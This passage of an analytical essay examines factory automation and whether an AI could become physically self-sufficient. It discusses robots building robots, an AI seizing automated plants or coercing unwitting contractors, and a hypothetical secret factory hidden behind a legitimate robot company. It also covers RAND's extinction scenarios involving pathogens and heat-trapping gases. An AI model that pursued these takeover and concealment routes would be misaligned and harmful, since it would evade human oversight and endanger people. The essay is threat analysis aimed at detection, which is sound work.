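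Those 4,000 mostly do simple, repetitive jobs. At BMW's plant in South Carolina, a humanoid from the American company Figure AI has moved parts from containers into trolleys. A BMW manager said such robots were still slower than people, according to Carscoops' *Walking, Talking Factory Robots Are Here, But Humans Are Still Faster* (2026). Yang describes robots from the Chinese company AgiBot working on electronics and car-part lines, and a wheeled model from Galbot that passed acceptance tests at the battery maker CATL in March. MERICS cites an estimate that humanoids in Chinese factories are half as efficient as people.

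Slow robots are a bigger problem for a car company than they would be for a self-sufficient AI. A robot that works at half a person's speed for 20 hours a day does more than a person does in an eight-hour shift. The range of jobs that robots can do without help is a more important limit, and moving boxes is a very small part of that range.

Counting humanoids may also be a poor way to measure progress. Ben Armstrong of MIT called them a "million-dollar solution to a one-hundred-dollar problem", since simpler equipment can do many repetitive jobs. General Motors is testing robots with arms and hands but no legs. Lee thinks specialised machines like these will usually need a person nearby, so progress with them would not persuade him that people were becoming unnecessary. Cotra would count any automation of the AI supply chain as progress, whatever the machines look like.

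### Factories where robots build robots

UBTECH opened a plant in the Chinese city of Liuzhou in September 2026 that can make 10,000 humanoids a year, according to Gasgoo's *One Unit Rolls Off Every 10 Minutes as "Robots Making Robots" Takes Shape* (2026). UBTECH's own robots stack goods, load machines and carry materials there, alongside human staff. Kanchwala (2026) adds in *China's UBTECH Opens World's First 10,000-Unit Humanoid Robot Factory* that robots help with testing.

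At one robot every ten minutes, the line needs less than five hours a day to make 10,000 robots a year. Running nonstop, it would make more than 50,000, so the stated capacity presumably assumes a single shift. A fully automated plant could use the idle hours if its suppliers kept up.

Another Chinese company, XPeng, has begun automated production of its IRON humanoid, according to Electrical Technology's *China Builds First Factory Where Robots Build More Robots* (2026). The Japanese company FANUC has used industrial robots to help build industrial robots for decades, so the headline is wrong to call this factory the first. Tesla and Figure AI also plan production lines that use their own humanoids.

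None of this comes close to a closed loop. Like Cornell's cubes, these robots help put together parts made in other factories, and people still do some of the assembly. A better sign of progress towards self-sufficiency would be robots that repaired the machines on the line or made the motors and sensors they now only carry.

### Outproducing a rival

An automated economy could be dangerous even while people still controlled it. Binder expects it to make more weapons of every kind, from artillery shells to drones, than any rival, without needing workers to build them or many soldiers to use them. A small country with an automated industry would not face the worker shortages that Ukraine's drone makers have had, and could become stronger than a much larger one.

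Binder calculates that a two-year head start would mean four times the production, assuming output doubles every year. If it doubles every two to four years, which seems more realistic with present methods, the same head start would mean only 1.4 to 2 times as much. The lead would also shrink if the first country ran short of energy or materials.

According to Forethought's podcast *When will AI transform the physical world?*, even a twofold lead might be decisive. Tom Davidson and Will MacAskill discuss why having twice a rival's GDP could bring the equivalent of 30 years of technological advantage, and whether authoritarian governments could lose the race to build advanced AI but win the race to automate industry.

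Nuclear weapons make this less certain. A country with a few hundred warheads that can survive an attack could deter an opponent with ten times as many drones. To overcome that deterrent, the leading country would need reliable defences or a way to destroy the warheads before they are launched. Its growing industry might eventually supply both, and a rival that feared this would have a reason to attack early.

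The effects inside a country may be harder to reverse. Governments have depended on their citizens for taxes and soldiers, and Binder argues that this dependence has helped to keep them accountable. He compares a fully automated state to one that lives on oil revenue and can ignore its people. The government of an automated state, or an AI that had replaced it, could also order mass killing without the cooperation of thousands of soldiers and factory workers.

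### Taking over factories and directing people

An AI could gain industrial power by taking over factories that people had already automated, instead of building its own. At UBTECH's plant, for example, one software system schedules production, directs deliveries and monitors the warehouse. An intruder in that system might be able to change what the plant makes, within the limits of its parts and tools. Today the staff would probably notice and could turn off the power. This protection weakens as machines replace the staff, so the danger increases well before automation is complete.

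Forethought notes that many routes to an AI takeover involve control of new physical infrastructure, so a faster industrial explosion could bring a takeover sooner. It also expects physical automation to begin later and move more slowly than the automation of thinking. Even with a good design for a humanoid robot, building millions would take years, while a newly trained AI can run in millions of copies at once. For some years, a very capable AI might therefore have few machines of its own.

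During that period an AI would have to work through people. Cotra thinks it could manipulate or coerce some of them into building what it needed, perhaps in secret. Many might never know whom they were working for, since a contractor who receives drawings and payment by email has little reason to ask whether the customer is human. Many manual workers might also be used to taking advice from an AI by then, as Davidson and Hadshar expect.

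### A factory built in secret

Suppose instead that an AI starts with 1,000 tons of equipment in a remote place and tries to reach a billion tons without anyone noticing. That is a millionfold increase, or 20 doublings, which would take 20 years at one doubling a year or 20 months at one a month.

The table scales up the NASA lunar factory's 100 tons, 120-metre disc and 1.7 megawatts to give a rough idea of the land and power involved.

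| Doublings | Equipment in tons | Land in square kilometres | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 0.1 | 17 megawatts |
| 5 | 32,000 | 4 | 540 megawatts |
| 10 | 1 million | 120 | 17 gigawatts |
| 15 | 33 million | 3,700 | 560 gigawatts |
| 20 | 1 billion | 119,000 | 18 terawatts |

The finished system would be slightly larger than Ohio and would use as much energy as the world does now. These figures are very uncertain, because the NASA team's power estimates varied widely. A factory on Earth could also save land by using several floors. But even a tenfold error in the power figure would move each row by only three or four doublings.

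Nobody could hide the later stages, because nearly all the power would end up as heat, which satellites can detect. Putting the factory underground would not remove that heat. In the early stages, however, the site would look like an ordinary industrial plant at 17 megawatts and could pass for a large data centre at 540 megawatts.

Whether detecting the growth would do any good depends on the doubling time. If officials became suspicious at 32,000 tons and needed a year to investigate and get permission to act, they would then find 64,000 tons of equipment if it doubled every year, or 131 million tons if it doubled every month. But monthly doubling is far beyond present methods. At two to four years per doubling, the whole project would take 40 to 80 years.

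The factory's purchases would be another sign. If it made 95 percent of its own equipment by weight, it would have to buy 50 tons of parts it couldn't make for the first doubling and about 50,000 tons for the eleventh. An AI could divide the early orders among several companies, but the later orders for chips and motors would be large enough to affect prices and delivery times for other buyers. To make its own advanced chips, the AI would have to buy lithography machines from ASML or develop a replacement.

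An AI could probably hide a factory's purpose more easily than the factory itself. It could run a successful robot company that had building permits, paid its electricity bills and sold most of what it made. Inspectors who looked at the company's land, power use and purchases would see only that it was growing. To detect the danger, they would have to find out who really controlled the machines and whether people could still shut them down.

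### Extinction and the need to survive

Cotra argues that AIs would need to be self-sufficient before they killed everyone, because otherwise they would be destroying themselves too. This argument about motive applies only to an AI that aims to survive, perhaps because it can pursue its goals only while it is running. An AI that someone had given the goal of killing everyone might be indifferent to its own shutdown afterwards. An AI could also misjudge how much it depended on people.

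RAND's May 2025 report *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* gives a different reason why self-sufficiency matters. Michael Vermeer, who proposed the project, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. His team started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, then tried to disprove it by considering nuclear war, disease and changes to the climate.

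The team found no plausible way for an AI to cause extinction with nuclear weapons, even if it launched all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads. Disease was a plausible threat. A pathogen that killed 99.99 percent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand might be enough for the species to recover. Several pathogens together might kill nearly everyone, but the AI would still have to reach communities that had isolated themselves. The climate scenario involved a few hundred million tons of industrial gases that trap far more heat than carbon dioxide. Vermeer thinks this could make the whole Earth uninhabitable for people.

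In RAND's view, an AI could cause human extinction only if it aimed to do so, controlled key physical systems, could persuade people and avoid detection, and could carry on without human maintainers. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity with pathogens* (2025) quotes the report's explanation of the last requirement. Once enough people had died, the infrastructure that AI now depends on "would almost certainly shut down", and the AI could not hunt for the survivors.

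This argument applies even to an AI that does not care whether it survives, since it would have to keep running long enough to finish. The argument works well for disease but is less convincing for the gases, which stay in the air for hundreds or thousands of years. Once an AI had released enough of them, the heating would continue without it, so it would need people or robots only until then. Gray goo would be similar if anyone could make it, because the replicators would continue without their maker.

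Making the gases would be a large obstacle in itself. A few hundred million tons is less than the world's yearly production of plastic, but making that much would still take a very large industry, which an AI would find about as hard to hide as the factory in the example above. The Sociable notes that RAND's report was unclear about how AI would help bring this about.

The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that studies threats to humanity, objects that the AI in RAND's scenarios acts too hastily. An AI that had already taken control could take as long as it liked. It could keep people alive to maintain its machines, order some of them to kill others, or have a small group make weapons under a false pretext. This is a reasonable objection to the idea that an AI must be self-sufficient before it takes over, and Cotra also thinks an AI might rule while it still depended on people for physical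 work. But the objection assumes that people have already lost control permanently, and bringing that about is most of the difficulty.

Harm short of extinction requires much less. An AI could kill millions of people by starting a nuclear war or releasing a dangerous pathogen, even if it couldn't run a mine. It might survive too, if enough people were left to keep its data centres working. Dependence on people therefore gives no protection against an AI that is reckless or that someone has told to kill. It does restrain an AI that is trying to survive. Cotra suggests asking how such an AI would try to become self-sufficient, so that people can watch for the early steps.
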